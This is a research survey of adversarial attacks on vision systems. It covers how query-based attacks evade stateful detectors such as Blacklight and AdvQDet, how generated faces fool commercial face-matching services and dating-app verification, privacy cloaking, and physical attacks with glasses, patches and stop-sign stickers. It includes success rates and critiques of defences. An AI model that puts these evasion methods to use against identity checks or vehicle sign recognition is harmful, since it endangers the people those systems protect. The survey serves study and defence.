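Chen and colleagues proposed the first stateful detector for these attacks. It uses a neural network to turn each image into 256 numbers, which are similar for images that look alike. For every new query, the detector computes the average distance to the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account. If the average falls below a cut-off, the service closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the cut-off so that about 0.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images would trigger an alarm.

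An attacker can still succeed against the detector, but has to keep opening accounts. The Boundary Attack used up 288 accounts per adversarial image, and the label-only version of NES used up 6,377. In both cases the detector raised an alarm about every 51 queries, which is the earliest it can respond because it needs 50 earlier queries.

Chen and colleagues also tested query blinding, in which attackers disguise their queries. The attacker rotates, brightens or otherwise alters each image before sending it, hoping that the detector will not link it to earlier queries and that the classifier will still give the same answer. The best version, which used a trained network to alter the images, succeeded for 76% of images, but the attacker still lost 97 accounts on average.

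How much protection this provides depends on how hard it is to get new accounts. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can easily open many accounts, and found that attackers who continued from a new one succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Feng and colleagues needed fewer accounts in their tests, from 2 for the Square Attack to 21 for HopSkipJump.

Li and colleagues' own detector, Blacklight, therefore compares each query with those from all accounts and rejects suspicious queries instead of closing accounts. To make this fast, it reduces each image to a short fingerprint:

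1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50, so that most small changes disappear. Values of 120 and 128, for example, can end up the same.
2. It lays the values out in one long line and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs.
3. It converts each run into a hash, a number that looks random and changes completely if any value in the run changes. A secret ingredient prevents attackers from computing the hashes themselves.
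4. It keeps the 50 largest hashes as the fingerprint.

Blacklight rejects a query if more than 25 of the 50 hashes in its fingerprint match those of an earlier query. Changing one pixel value enough to survive the rounding affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, so an attacker has to make many such changes to alter the fingerprint.

In Li and colleagues' tests, Blacklight detected most attacks within seven queries, and no attacker who kept going after rejections succeeded within 100,000 queries. An attacker could instead stop at each rejection and wait for the service to clear its records. If the records were cleared daily, the fastest attack would take about three years.

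### Learning from the rejections

An attacker can learn from a rejection as well as from a label. Feng and colleagues use rejections to find out how different two queries must be for both to get through. They then space the attack's later queries just far enough apart to pass but close enough to be informative. If the service still rejects one, they replace it with another random query.

They tested six attacks against four stateful defences, one of which protects a malware classifier. Against each defence, at least one attack succeeded almost every time. For example, NES succeeded against Blacklight on all 100 ImageNet pictures, compared with none before the change. It averaged 10,551 queries, about the same as the median Li and colleagues had measured without any defence. HopSkipJump succeeded on only half of the ImageNet pictures, and the Boundary Attack on 38%.

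When Blacklight was set to reject queries more readily, all the attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time on CIFAR-10, and the share of ordinary images it rejected rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), a randomised version of a newer label-only attack never set off Blacklight on ImageNet.

### Newer detectors and a disagreement

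The designers of three later detectors, GWAD, QPA and AdvQDet, reported that Feng and colleagues' strategy never succeeded against these detectors. Ali, Azad and colleagues at Birmingham City University tested all three and found weaknesses in each (*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*).

GWAD detects attacks from the differences between successive queries rather than from the images themselves. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded against it more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.05. QPA groups similar queries and flags suspicious groups. Its original tests mostly used L2 budgets, and it stopped 99% of Square Attacks with an L2 budget. With an L∞ budget of 0.05, however, the default attack succeeded on 32.5% of ImageNet pictures.

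AdvQDet was much harder to evade. It compares images using a version of CLIP trained to recognise altered copies, and it usually detects an attack by the third query. Feng and colleagues' strategy failed completely against it because almost every query triggered an alarm, so the attacker could not learn which queries would pass.

Ali and colleagues therefore designed DazzlePatch, which hides the similarity between queries by surrounding the centre of the attacked picture with the border of a different photograph each time. Only the finished image has to stay within the budget, so the attacker restores the original border at the end. They also tried adding a defence that randomly crops and resizes each incoming image, which removes part of the misleading border. The table gives the share of 200 ImageNet pictures for which the attack had succeeded by each stage. The attacker started each run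 from a new random point.

| Budget and number of runs | AdvQDet | AdvQDet with random cropping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, one run | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 0.05, ten runs | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 0.07, 16 runs | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 0.09, 22 runs | 75.5% | 49.0% |

AdvQDet's designers had tested it with a budget of 0.05, so the 75.5% overstates how badly it fails under their own assumptions. At that budget, DazzlePatch succeeded on 39% of the pictures, and random cropping cut this to 21.5%. A better attack might raise the success rates against cropping. When Ali and colleagues adapted DazzlePatch to the cropping and allowed more queries, its success rate in a single run rose from 11% to 17%.

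Lee, Fang and Chang are more optimistic about the detector they published in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026). It first looks for similar queries using fingerprints with extra secret randomness, then checks whether the classifier's scores for those queries follow a pattern over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift, whereas scores for similar ordinary pictures should not.

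Feng and colleagues' strategy never succeeded against the first stage of this detector within 50,000 queries. Lee and colleagues argue that any attacker who adapts to the detector would need to add so much noise that the attack would defeat its own purpose. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump had to change each pixel value randomly by up to about 18 levels to get queries past this detector, compared with 8 levels to get them past Blacklight.

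This conclusion is open to doubt because the test used only 20 pictures per dataset. An attack that works 10% of the time would fail on all 20 about one time in eight. The attack may also have been weak. On CIFAR-10 it failed every time against Blacklight too, whereas Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% for HopSkipJump and 98% for the Boundary Attack.

The argument about noise also depends on attackers varying their queries by adding noise. DazzlePatch varies the border instead, and none of that border remains in the finished image. Lee and colleagues' detector might still recognise the unchanged centre, because it compares small pieces of images and its designers expected attackers to vary the background. Neither team tested the other's method, so it is unclear whether the detector would catch DazzlePatch.

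### False alarms, storage and attacks without queries

Ordinary users also send similar pictures. Lee and colleagues tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of successive camera stills, and it flagged all of them with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. Their own detector flagged none, because the scores did not drift. This is better evidence for their detector than its result against the adaptive attack.

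AdvQDet has a similar problem with traffic signs. Ali and colleagues found that it mistook 91% of pictures of 30 km/h signs for copies of pictures from another class, and 32% with a stricter definition of similarity. AdvQDet answers a suspected attack with the label it gave to the most similar earlier picture, so a driver-assistance system that relied on it could receive the wrong speed limit.

Short fingerprints take little storage, but storage still limits how long a service can remember queries. Blacklight needs about 2 GB per million queries. AdvQDet would need about 95 GB for a million users with 100 queries each, according to its paper. Once a service clears its records, an attacker can start again, and DazzlePatch relies on this for its repeated runs. With daily clearing, its 22 runs would take about three weeks and some 15,000 queries per picture.

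A detector that fails to stop an attack can still warn the operator. AdvQDet flagged about 41% of DazzlePatch's queries in the first run, or nearly 300 alarms for each picture. An operator who investigated these alarms might notice the attack and respond in ways the tests did not include. QPA flagged only about 3% of DazzlePatch's queries.

Some attackers have no reason to send similar queries. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants any error, rather than an error on a particular picture, can send unrelated photographs until the model makes an ordinary mistake. This takes about 13 attempts with a model that is 92% accurate.

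Transfer attacks also leave no series of queries to detect, because the attacker sends only the finished image. Chen and colleagues propose combining their detector with a form of adversarial training that uses attacks computed on several other models. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of transferred Carlini–Wagner images from 59% to 16% when any wrong label counted as success, and from 19% to 1% when the attacker had to produce a chosen label. But the error rate on unaltered images rose from 8% to 15%. The attacker in this test also used only one substitute model.

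## How are face recognition systems attacked with digital images?

An attacker alters or generates a digital face image until its embedding falls on the wrong side of the face recognition system's match threshold. If the attacker has the model's parameters, changing pixel values by one or two levels out of 255 is usually enough. In 2025, researchers generated faces that one commercial service matched to a chosen person more than 90% of the time at its default threshold, though far less often at the strictest recommended one.

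### Moving an embedding across the threshold

A face recognition model has no class for the person under attack, so the attacker works with a reference photograph r. Let f(x) be the embedding of image x, scaled to length 1. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, define both kinds of attack by the squared distance between two embeddings:

D(x, r) = ‖f(x) − f(r)‖² = 2 − 2 cos(f(x), f(r))

- **Impersonation:** minimise D(x′, r), where r shows the person the attacker wants to match.
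- **Evasion:** maximise D(x′, r), where r is another photograph of the attacker.

In both cases, the altered image x′ must stay within ε of the original. PGD works as it does against a classifier, but with D in place of the loss. The Carlini–Wagner attack needs a different penalty because these models have no logits. For evasion, Yang and colleagues use max(δ − D, 0), where δ = 2 − 2T is the distance corresponding to the match threshold T. The penalty reaches zero once the two photographs stop matching.

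Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder but evasion easier, so it helps protect a login but also helps people hide from a watch list. *AdvFaces* (2019), an early attack that trained a network to generate the altering pattern, used a threshold of 0.28 for the ArcFace model, at a false match rate of 0.1%. Suppose an attacker's photograph has a similarity of 0.05 to the target's photograph and 0.60 to the attacker's own stored one. Impersonation must raise the first figure by 0.23, and evasion must lower the second by just over 0.32. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.40, impersonation needs an increase of 0.35, but evasion needs a decrease of just over 0.20.

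Yang and colleagues measured the smallest image changes that fooled 15 models, using photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set. With an iterated attack and full access to the model, the median L∞ change was between 0.8 and 1.4 levels for impersonation and between 1.1 and 1.8 for evasion. ArcFace, one of the more accurate models, needed 1.2 for impersonation and 1.5 for evasion. More accurate models were not noticeably harder to fool, but larger networks generally resisted better than small ones designed for phones. The match thresholds were chosen for the best accuracy on LFW, so impersonation would need larger changes at a stricter threshold.

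### Pixel changes, make-up and edited portraits

Attackers rarely have the parameters of a system in use, so most recent attacks rely on transfer from substitute models. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *Adv-TGD*, compare ten such attacks with their own, which uses a diffusion model to edit the face in a photograph. Some of the ten add faint pixel noise, and some draw make-up onto the face. The table gives impersonation success for six of the attacks on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, at a threshold with a nominal false match rate of 1%.

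| Attack | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered photograph) | 2.1% | 5.6% | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| TIP-IM, pixel noise | 40.0% | 55.6% | 37.9% | 48.1% |
| P3-Mask, pixel noise | 71.3% | 80.9% | 58.4% | 67.6% |
| CLIP2Protect, make-up | 46.2% | 78.5% | 41.3% | 71.4% |
| DiffAM, make-up | 62.1% | 87.0% | 61.1% | 82.0% |
| DiffAIM, diffusion edit | 80.6% | 90.4% | 64.1% | 93.1% |
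| Ahmadieh and Karimian, diffusion edit | 90.6% | 94.8% | 63.4% | 96.2% |

The newest edits do best on three of the four models, but make-up doesn't consistently beat noise. For example, P3-Mask beats CLIP2Protect on three models.

A false match rate of 1% is also very loose, 10,000 times the one in a million that NIST's current test uses by default. On MobileFace, 13.6% of the unaltered photographs already matched the target, so the attack does not account for all of the 96.2%. The test had only five target people, and one face that resembles many others can shift the success rate considerably. *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2023) is more informative because it reports success on the same four models at false match rates of 1% and 0.1%.

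Both works also tested Face++, a commercial service, and report the confidence scores it returned. Higher scores show that one attack is stronger than another, but not how many images would pass at a given threshold.

It is also unclear how many of the edited portraits are adversarial examples in the strict sense. Ahmadieh and Karimian say that the jawline, eye shape and skin texture change to match the target's. Their image-quality measures show that the edited picture stays close to the original overall, but not that a person would still recognise the original face. If people also saw the target's face in the edited picture, the model's answer would be less of a mistake.

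### A new face with a matching embedding

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, generate a new face instead of altering a photograph. The face looks clearly different from the target, for instance because it has another apparent gender, but its embedding is close enough to the target's to match.

An embedding of d numbers, scaled to length 1, is a point on a sphere in d dimensions. Kim and colleagues conjecture that faces sharing a visible attribute fill a smaller sphere inside it, which spans only k of those dimensions. For a target without the attribute, they find the point on the smaller sphere closest to the target's embedding by projecting the embedding onto the k dimensions and scaling the result back to length 1.

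The cosine similarity between the target and this closest point equals the length of the projection before scaling. For example, projecting the point (0.6, 0.8) onto the first axis leaves a length of 0.6, and the angle between the point and that axis has a cosine of 0.6. In d dimensions, the squares of the coordinates add up to 1. If the target's embedding is equally likely to point in any direction, each square averages 1/d, so the k that survive the projection add up to k/d on average:

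E[cos²] = k/d

With k = 128 and d = 512, the expected squared cosine is 0.25, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.5. Kim and colleagues put typical thresholds at no more than 70 degrees, a cosine of about 0.34. The point on the smaller sphere is very likely to match at 70 degrees, because the squared cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.027 and the threshold's square, 0.117, is almost five standard deviations below the mean. By comparison, two unrelated random embeddings typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

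The uneven spread of real embeddings helped the attack. When Kim and colleagues built the smaller sphere from actual faces, they measured higher similarities than the formula predicts. The conjecture about attributes has less support. Mixtures of embeddings preserved a shared gender or race well, but were less reliable for young children and people wearing hats.

An attacker can use a matching embedding only with a picture that produces it, so the researchers used networks that turn embeddings back into faces. On ViT-KPRPE, an open face recognition model, the better of two such networks produced successful faces for 74% to 99.9% of LFW targets, depending on the attribute. The model's measured false match rate on LFW was 0.00% at the threshold used, which makes these results much stronger evidence than similar success rates at a 1% false match rate.

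### Tests on a commercial face-matching service

A commercial service keeps its embeddings hidden but may return a similarity score for two photographs. Kim and colleagues compared each target's photograph with the same 100 face images and used the scores to work out roughly where the target's embedding lay. They chose all 100 images in advance, so no query depended on an earlier answer, unlike in the attacks that stateful detectors look for. Besides the 100 comparisons for each target, the attack needs a larger set of comparisons among the 100 images themselves, but only once.

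They tested the attack on Amazon's CompareFaces, which has a default threshold of 0.8. Amazon recommends 0.99 for law enforcement. The table shows the range of success rates across the attributes they tried, using the better face-generating network for LFW and FairFace, a dataset with a balanced mix of racial groups.

| Attack | Target photographs | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
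| 2025 diffusion method by Salar and colleagues, transfer only | CelebA-HQ | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Kim and colleagues, transfer only | LFW | 23.8–48.0% | 2.3–7.1% |
| The same | FairFace | At most 0.01% | 0% |
| The same | CelebA-HQ | 22.2–62.8% | 1.2–6.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, with 100 images | LFW | 86.5–91.5% | 4.5–6.0% |
| The same | FairFace | 91.0–93.9% | 12.3–13.7% |
| The same | CelebA-HQ | 92.0–99.2% | 8.6–41.0% |

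The main result is a 93.9% success rate at the default threshold, compared with at most 13.7% at a threshold of 0.99 in the same tests. The stricter threshold blocked most of the generated faces, but how many it blocks depends on the target photographs and the chosen attribute, since the success rate on CelebA-HQ was 41%. These thresholds are confidence scores, not false match rates, so the results cannot be compared directly with those for IR152 or FaceNet.

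The FairFace rows also show that a transfer test on one dataset can be misleading. Without queries, the attack succeeded on up to 48% of LFW targets but on almost none from FairFace. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary PGD images computed to make another open model give a wrong answer. Of these, 87.6% transferred on LFW and 5.3% on FairFace. More than three quarters of the photographs in both LFW and a common training set show white people, compared with fewer than a quarter in FairFace. The researchers' explanation is that models trained on unbalanced data differ more on types of faces that were rare in training, so an image that fools one model may not fool another.

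A face image made to attack one service can also work against products that use that service. Kim and colleagues generated profile pictures from their own selfies, and these passed the verification checks of two dating apps known to use Amazon's service. A third app, whose supplier they could not confirm, was partly vulnerable. They give no success rate, so these trials show only that such an attack is possible.

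### Faces that match many people

Kim and colleagues' attack needs a photograph of the target. An attacker without one can try a master face, a synthetic face designed to match as many people as possible. Embeddings of real faces cluster in some regions of the sphere, so a face whose embedding lies in a crowded region should match more strangers than a typical face.

Early master faces worked on older models, but follow-up studies found that on modern ones they succeeded no more often than the false match rate. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, revived the attack by fitting master faces to a particular commercial service. Many companies disclose which face-matching service they use, and anyone can pay to use the same one. An attacker can therefore learn how the service's embeddings are distributed from the scores it returns,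 even if the company's login returns only "accept" or "reject".

With 5 to 30 attempts, these faces succeeded 2.0 to 8.2 times as often as ordinary strangers' faces at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and 1.8 to 9.5 times as often at 1 in 100,000. The absolute success rates are still low. At 1 in 10,000, thirty unrelated faces have about a 0.3% chance of producing a match, and the largest increase would raise this to about 2.5%. At 1 in 100,000, the maximum is about 0.3%. An attacker is therefore unlikely to get into one particular account, but one who can try thousands of accounts could get into some of them.

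The result also weakens the common assumption in security planning that the false match rate shows how often an attacker without inside knowledge can succeed. A tenfold error in that estimate is serious if the operator chose a threshold that keeps the risk just acceptable.

### Defences and their cost

Adversarial training makes embedding models harder to fool, as it does classifiers, but reduces their accuracy more. Yang and colleagues trained six face models on images altered by up to 8 levels. The median change an iterated attack needed to fool them rose from less than 2 levels to about 10 or more. The six models' accuracy on LFW, where guessing would give 50%, was between 85% and 91%, compared with more than 98% for the 15 ordinary models.

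The loss is much larger at a realistic threshold. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the four adversarially trained models that Kim and colleagues tested accepted only 13% to 52% of genuine pairs. Few operators could use a system that rejects about half or more of its legitimate users.

The attack with 100 images never succeeded against these four models, but the simpler version, which used no scores from the model under attack, succeeded on up to 12% of targets. Because the 100-image attack did worse with more information, it is probably badly suited to these models, and its failure does not show that they are secure. Kim and colleagues suspect that using the scores hurts the attack because the robust models' scores follow a very different pattern from those of the attacker's own model.

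The generated faces succeeded 76% to 91% of the time against a certified face model from 2024, which accepted 84% of genuine pairs at the same false match rate. This does not contradict the model's guarantee, which covers small pixel changes but not newly generated faces.

Raising the threshold is a more direct response to this attack. For the average similarity √(k/d) to reach the threshold T, the attacker needs

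k ≥ d · T²

Out of 512 dimensions, the attack needs 60 for a threshold of 0.34 and 128 for 0.5. Each extra dimension requires another image in the batch, so doubling the threshold quadruples the number of images needed.

But a higher threshold on an existing model also rejects more genuine users. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a prototype to keep photographs of the same person closer together, which allowed a threshold of 0.3 to 0.4 instead of about 0.2. At least 97% of generated faces matched their target on two ordinary models, compared with between 2.5% and 15.5% on the prototype. The formula alone cannot explain this drop, because it gives a requirement of only 82 dimensions at a threshold of 0.4 and the attack used 100. The attack may have been poorly suited to the prototype's scores, as with the adversarially trained models, and an attack adapted to the prototype might do better.

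The share of genuine pairs that a strict threshold rejects depends on the model and the photographs. In NIST's results for border photographs, even a mid-ranking algorithm rejected only about 1% of genuine pairs at a very strict setting. This suggests that an operator with good cameras and a modern model can set a much higher threshold than most attack papers use without rejecting many genuine pairs.

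A service could also add noise to its scores or return only a decision. Noise makes ordinary matching less accurate, and Kim and colleagues argue that European rules on explaining automated decisions may make it difficult to hide scores. Hiding scores at the login would not stop Paik and colleagues' attack if the supplier still sells them to everyone.

### Cloaking photographs for privacy

Some people alter their own photographs to avoid recognition. *Fawkes* (2020) introduced a tool that "cloaks" pictures before their owner posts them, making small changes that move each picture's embedding towards that of a different person. A company that trains its model on these pictures should then learn the wrong features for that user and fail to recognise them in a new, unaltered photograph, such as one from a security camera. The paper claims at least 95% protection regardless of how the company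 trains its model.

*LowKey* (2021) presented its tool as the first of its kind to work against commercial face recognition services and reported that a rival tool, Fawkes, was "ineffective in every experiment".

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that neither tool can provide lasting protection, because users cannot change a cloaked photograph after a company has copied it, but the company can choose or retrain its model at any time. By contrast, an attacker who submits an altered face to a login acts second and can adapt to the model the defender has already chosen.

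They tested this on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, one person cloaked all of their online pictures, and the model then tried to identify that person in unaltered ones. An ordinary model made errors on 55% to 77% of these, compared with 8% for people who had not cloaked their pictures. Three findings then count against the tools:

- **Retraining:** The researchers ran the public tools on other people's photographs and trained a model to give cloaked and ordinary pictures of a person similar embeddings. Its error rate for cloaked users was no higher than for anyone else.
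- **Waiting:** The first version of Fawkes worked only against the model its designers had targeted. An update in April 2021 fooled several more but failed against MagFace, published a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a face recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP.
- **Old pictures:** If a user had cloaked half of their pictures with the first version of Fawkes and half with the update, a model that the update fooled completely on its own had an error rate of only 6%. Even one uncloaked picture online greatly reduced the protection.

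A company could do this without giving up accuracy by using its most accurate model normally and the robust one only when the first has low confidence. In the tests, fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures went through both models.

Cloaked pictures were also easy to detect. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector on pictures of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. It caught 99.8% of the cloaked pictures, and 99.8% of those it flagged were cloaked. Detectors of adversarial images usually fail once an attacker adapts to them, but a user whose pictures are already online cannot adapt. An impostor at a login can, so the result is weak evidence about whether adversarial faces can be detected there.

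The tests used carefully prepared pictures and only one cloaking user at a time, which may have made recognition easier than it would be in practice. But they counted only the model's first guess, while police could work from a list of 50 candidates. The argument about timing does not depend on either detail. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legal limits on face recognition.

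Researchers still propose new privacy tools, often with make-up or diffusion models, but many of them measure how often an altered photograph matches someone else, not how often it still matches its owner. A photograph can do both. If two people's embeddings are at right angles, a point halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to each, well above ArcFace's threshold of 0.28. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that most work on adversarial make-up has studied impersonation, although the make-up can also protect privacy. Ahmadieh and Karimian push the edited face away from the original person, but their success rate counts only matches with the target. To show that a tool protects privacy, its designers would need to report how often the altered pictures still match their owner, including on models released after the tool.

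## Do attacks still work in front of a camera?

Altering an object instead of an image file can fool a vision system, but results vary much more than in digital tests. Stickers on a stop sign misled laboratory classifiers in more than 80% of video frames. When researchers drove four commercial cars towards signs altered by three published methods, 28 of the 30 combinations tested never worked. Faces printed on T-shirts, with no computed pattern, matched their targets about 99% of the time in tests on two face recognition systems.

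### What happens between the pattern and the pixels

A digital attacker sets every pixel value exactly, but an attacker in front of a camera controls only the object. Printing, distance, angle, lighting and image processing all change the adversarial pattern before it reaches the network.

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) needed to change the pixels of a digital face by only 1.7 levels on average to make a face recognition network name the wrong person. They found that printing a pattern and scanning it again changed it by 22.9 levels on average, more than 13 times as much. Printers also cannot reproduce every colour that a file can store.

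Distance removes fine detail. If a camera moves twice as far away, four neighbouring points of a pattern fall on one pixel, and a pattern that alternates between +8 and −8 levels averages to zero. Changing the angle squeezes the pattern, and changing the lighting makes all of it brighter or darker. The system then crops, straightens and resizes the picture, so the pattern rarely lands on the same pixels twice. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, add that a camera may not register a very faint pattern. An attacker who alters a road sign also cannot control the background, which digital attacks usually change along with the object.

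### Searching for a pattern that survives

Attackers compensate by searching for a pattern that works across many simulated photographs. The method is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which attackers also use against defences with random components. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed it for physical objects. For a target label y′, they look for the altered object x′ that maximises

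E[ log P(y′ | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Each t is a random set of viewing conditions, such as angle, distance, brightness and camera noise, and E is the average over many such sets. The first term rewards a high probability for the target label. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the visible difference between the altered object and the original x, as the camera would see them.

Suppose an attacker compares two equally visible patterns from three angles. The classifier's probability for the target label is 99%, 5% and 5% with the first pattern, and 60% from every angle with the second. The average log probabilities are −2.00 and −0.51, so the search selects the second pattern, which would produce the target label from all three angles.

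Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier whose parameters they had. In simulation, they altered 1,000 photographs and generated 1,000 random views of each, and the classifier gave the label they had chosen for 96.4% of the views. They then 3D-printed two altered objects, a turtle and a baseball, and photographed each 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and gave it another wrong label in 16. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 and recognised it in 10.

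Two objects are enough to prove that physical adversarial examples exist, but too few to give a typical success rate. Athalye and colleagues tested 200 altered objects only in simulation, where the average success rate was 83.4% and some objects fell far below it. They also found that fooling the classifier under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. Many physical attacks therefore use a visible pattern and rely on people not recognising it as an attack.

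### Glasses and stickers

Sharif and colleagues had already used a visible pattern in 2016, printed in colour on spectacle frames that covered about 6% of the face image. They searched for colours that worked on a set of photographs of the wearer, with the frames slightly shifted and tilted each time, to cope with changes of pose. They also favoured smooth patterns in printable colours.

Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with a neutral expression. They attacked two networks that they had full access to, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs, and the table gives the share in which the attack succeeded. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence also reached a threshold.

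| Wearer | People the network knew | Evasion | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| B | 10 | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| C, larger frames | 10 | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Evasion was easier than impersonation, as expected, because any wrong name counts as success. Impersonation worked either almost always or rarely, depending on the wearer, the target and the network, so an average over all the photographs would describe none of the six cases well. Photographs from one session are also very similar, so 40 of them are much weaker evidence than photographs of 40 different wearers would be.

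Wearing glasses of any kind may have affected the results. Of the three researchers, only wearer C wore glasses in the smaller network's training photographs, and C never evaded that network with normal-sized frames. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with C. If so, that may also have helped wearer B, who was trying to impersonate C on the same network.

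The glasses worked only for the person whose photographs the attacker had used. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a sticker that works in any scene. They optimised it over random photographs, positions, sizes and rotations so that it could not depend on what else was in the picture. They explain that an ImageNet classifier has to choose one label for a picture that may show several things, so it learns to pick the most conspicuous, and the sticker is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

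"Adversarial Patch" measured success rates only for patches inserted digitally, using 400 test images for each patch size and five ImageNet models. The patch worked far better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size. The paper also demonstrated the attack in front of a camera, but gave no success rate for it. A network labelled a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence, and "toaster" with 99% after the researchers put a sticker of the patch beside the banana. The sticker also had some effect on a phone app that they had not trained it to fool, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

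### Stop signs in the laboratory and on the road

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and tried to make two classifiers label it as a speed limit sign. They had built both classifiers and had full access to them. One classified 17 types of American sign, and the other was trained on German signs, with the German stop signs replaced by American ones.

The stationary test used photographs of the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The first classifier gave the chosen speed limit in all 15 and the second in 12. The drive-by test used every tenth frame of a video filmed with a phone on a car travelling at up to 20 miles per hour. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of these frames on the first classifier and 87.5% on the second. A photograph or frame counted only if the classifier correctly classified an unaltered sign under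 matching conditions, so ordinary errors did not inflate the rates.

A car has to find a sign before it can read it, but in these tests people had cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When the cropping was partly random, the share of pictures read as the chosen speed limit fell to about 70% on one classifier and 60% on the other. Object detectors, which find and label objects in a whole scene, were harder to fool at first, as *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported. But Eykholt and colleagues soon fooled a detector with an improved version of their attack.

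Commercial cars provide a harder test, because the attacker doesn't know which recognition model they use or what else the software does with its output. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four recent cars from leading brands. It tried three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the recognition model, and computed each attack on two open models. Two of the cars display stop signs and three display speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack, open model, car and sign. Each combination was tested in three drives at 5 miles per hour on a sunny rooftop car park.

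The cars displayed every unaltered sign. Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign in all three runs, and the other 28 never did. Both successes involved a stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer between models. The published rates also did not predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a rate of 18.9% worked in all three runs of one combination.

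Part of the gap arises because the teams measured success differently. The earlier papers mostly averaged over video frames, whereas Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Three of the four cars store a sign from the moment they detect it until they pass it. In a separate test with the car standing still, one second's view was enough for the cars to store the sign, and they still had it stored a minute after it went out of sight.

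Suppose a car remembers a stop sign once it detects it, and gets ten independent chances to do so. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time, the chance that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because an attack that works only 10% of the time will succeed at least once in ten chances about 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results this way, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

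Memory cannot explain all the failures, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled has it. Poor transfer from the open models to the cars' own models is a more likely cause. The original teams had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks. Weak copies are a less likely cause, because on open models the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals or better.

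### Evading face recognition with patches, paint and phone screens

The digital attacks on face recognition assume that someone can submit an image file. Three recent studies instead tested people in front of a camera, and all three used patterns meant to prevent a match.

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) used only the similarity scores from one model, ArcFace, to compute a grey forehead patch meant to work for any wearer. Ten people wore the patch in 60-second videos, once indoors and once in daylight, while walking towards the camera and moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. The researchers compared each frame with the photographs in a public dataset and ten reference photographs of each participant to find the best match. The table gives the share of frames in which the model identified the wearer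 as someone else.

| Model | Dataset | Indoor light | Daylight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, used to compute the patch | LFW | 63.4% | 65.5% |
| ArcFace | CelebA | 66.6% | 71.6% |
| FaceNet, not used | LFW | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| FaceNet | CelebA | 99.1% | 99.4% |

The rates on FaceNet are higher even though the attack never used that model, which suggests that FaceNet is easier to disturb. In Kaznacheev and colleagues' digital tests, pasting part of another person's forehead over the same area stopped FaceNet from matching 68% of LFW pairs, compared with 86% for the computed patch. ArcFace failed on only 6% of pairs with the pasted forehead and 81% with the computed patch, so the pattern itself clearly mattered for ArcFace. The video results include no such comparison. They also come from only ten people, however many frames each video contains, and a system using ArcFace that needs only one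 good frame would still have recognised the wearer in about a third of the videos.

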